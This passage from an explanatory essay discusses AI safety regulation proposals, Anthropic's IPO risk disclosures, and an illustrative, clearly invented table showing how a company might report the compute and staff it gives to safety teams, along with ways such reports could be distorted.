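Amodei has proposed making some of these arrangements compulsory. In June he called for qualified third parties to test the most compute-intensive models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his November outline adds risk assessments before training or internal use, embedded evaluators, and minimum safety standards that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further. The outline also includes a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors.

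The power to block a model would work like a safety threshold that leadership can't rewrite, although these proposals don't set a safety budget. The waiting period would reduce the number of chips evaluators need at one time. The evaluation that needed 120 chips over two weeks would need 20 over 12 weeks. This helps only if leadership doesn't respond to the longer schedule by giving the evaluators fewer than 20.

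The legal definition of a catastrophe would also affect how much work safety teams have to do. A draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute. OpenAI's own framework sets its level of severe harm far higher, so a company that planned its evaluations around that level would probably need many more tests under the bill. The Cato Institute favors a clear threshold but warns that officials could abuse a power to shut down models.

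Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. That would give leadership a reason to consider more of the harm to outsiders when setting budgets, but also another reason to avoid putting refusals of safety teams' requests in writing.

A strong federal law is unlikely to pass soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that President Trump opposes binding rules and that Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override his veto. Wiblin sees some signs that protection for AI whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports could attract majorities that large. Either measure could reveal that a safety team is short of compute or staff, but neither would give the team more chips.

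### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about important risks and can be sued for misleading statements. A figure for safety spending would therefore be more credible in a prospectus than in a blog post. The September draft of Anthropic's prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no such figure, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

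Anthropic filed the public version of its IPO filing on 26 October, with 93 of its 335 pages devoted to risk factors. One risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, is that models could develop too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a related warning that Anthropic may have too little time to evaluate and safeguard new models. Investors can't learn from either warning whether the safety teams have asked for more people or chips. Companies also write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list of dangers isn't evidence that a company spends heavily on preventing them.

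The prospectus also describes Anthropic's commitments to buy compute, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts at roughly $800 billion. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Investors can see from the total how much compute Anthropic expects to pay for, but not how much of it will go to safety. If Anthropic added that share to its regular financial reports, investors could follow it over time.

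### A model disclosure

A useful disclosure would show what safety teams asked for as well as what they received. The table is an invented quarterly report for a company with 1,000 units of compute.

| Safety work | Requested | Approved | Delivered | Share of company's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 75 | 75 | 72 | 7.2% |
| Evaluations | 30 | 24 | 24 | 2.4% |
| Research | 60 | 36 | 27 | 2.7% |
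| Total | 165 | 135 | 123 | 12.3% |

The company also reports that it refused 20 units because no chips were available and 10 because another project was worth more. Nine of the 40 approved positions on its safety teams are unfilled, five of them for more than six months.

The separate rows show that monitoring received almost everything it asked for, while research received only 45% of its request. The unfilled positions could partly explain this gap if most of them are in research. Someone who saw only the total might be satisfied, because the company gave safety 12.3% of its compute and approved 82% of the requests.

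Trade secrecy is a reasonable objection to publishing all of this. A rival that knew monitoring added 20% to the compute used by the monitored activity could divide the 72 units by 0.2 and work out that the company monitored 360 units of activity. Publishing only percentages wouldn't hide this completely, since 7.2% would still imply that the company monitored 36% of its compute. To reveal less, the company could publish the figures six months late or combine monitoring and evaluations into one figure. Its total compute isn't fully secret, since Epoch AI already estimates the computing capacity of the largest developers. Companies that follow the EU code also already give a regulator confidential details of their models.

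Relabelling is harder to prevent because people disagree about what counts as safety work. If the company reclassified 30 units of product reliability as safety research, its safety share would rise from 12.3% to 15.3%. Comparing that share with the safety team's requests could expose the change, because the team would not have asked for those 30 units. The company should also recalculate earlier quarters whenever it changes a definition, as companies often do in their financial accounts. An evaluator could also check a random sample of the jobs labelled as safety. If one job in ten had the wrong label, a sample of 30 jobs would include at least one mislabelled job about 96% of the time.

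Request figures are the easiest to distort. An executive who doesn't want to report refusals can tell a safety lead informally which requests to leave out. If the team in the table requested only the 135 units it expected to get, the company could report that it had approved every request. Safety teams could also misuse the report, for example by asking for 250 units to make leadership look stingy.

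Companies could therefore publish the compute delivered and the number of unfilled positions, using chip logs and personnel records. They could give the requests and refusals to an evaluator in confidence. Both sides would then feel less pressure to write with outside readers in mind, though executives may still worry about lawsuits or a critical evaluator. If requests fell sharply while the company kept releasing models at the same rate, the evaluator would have good reason to ask safety staff in private what they had left out.
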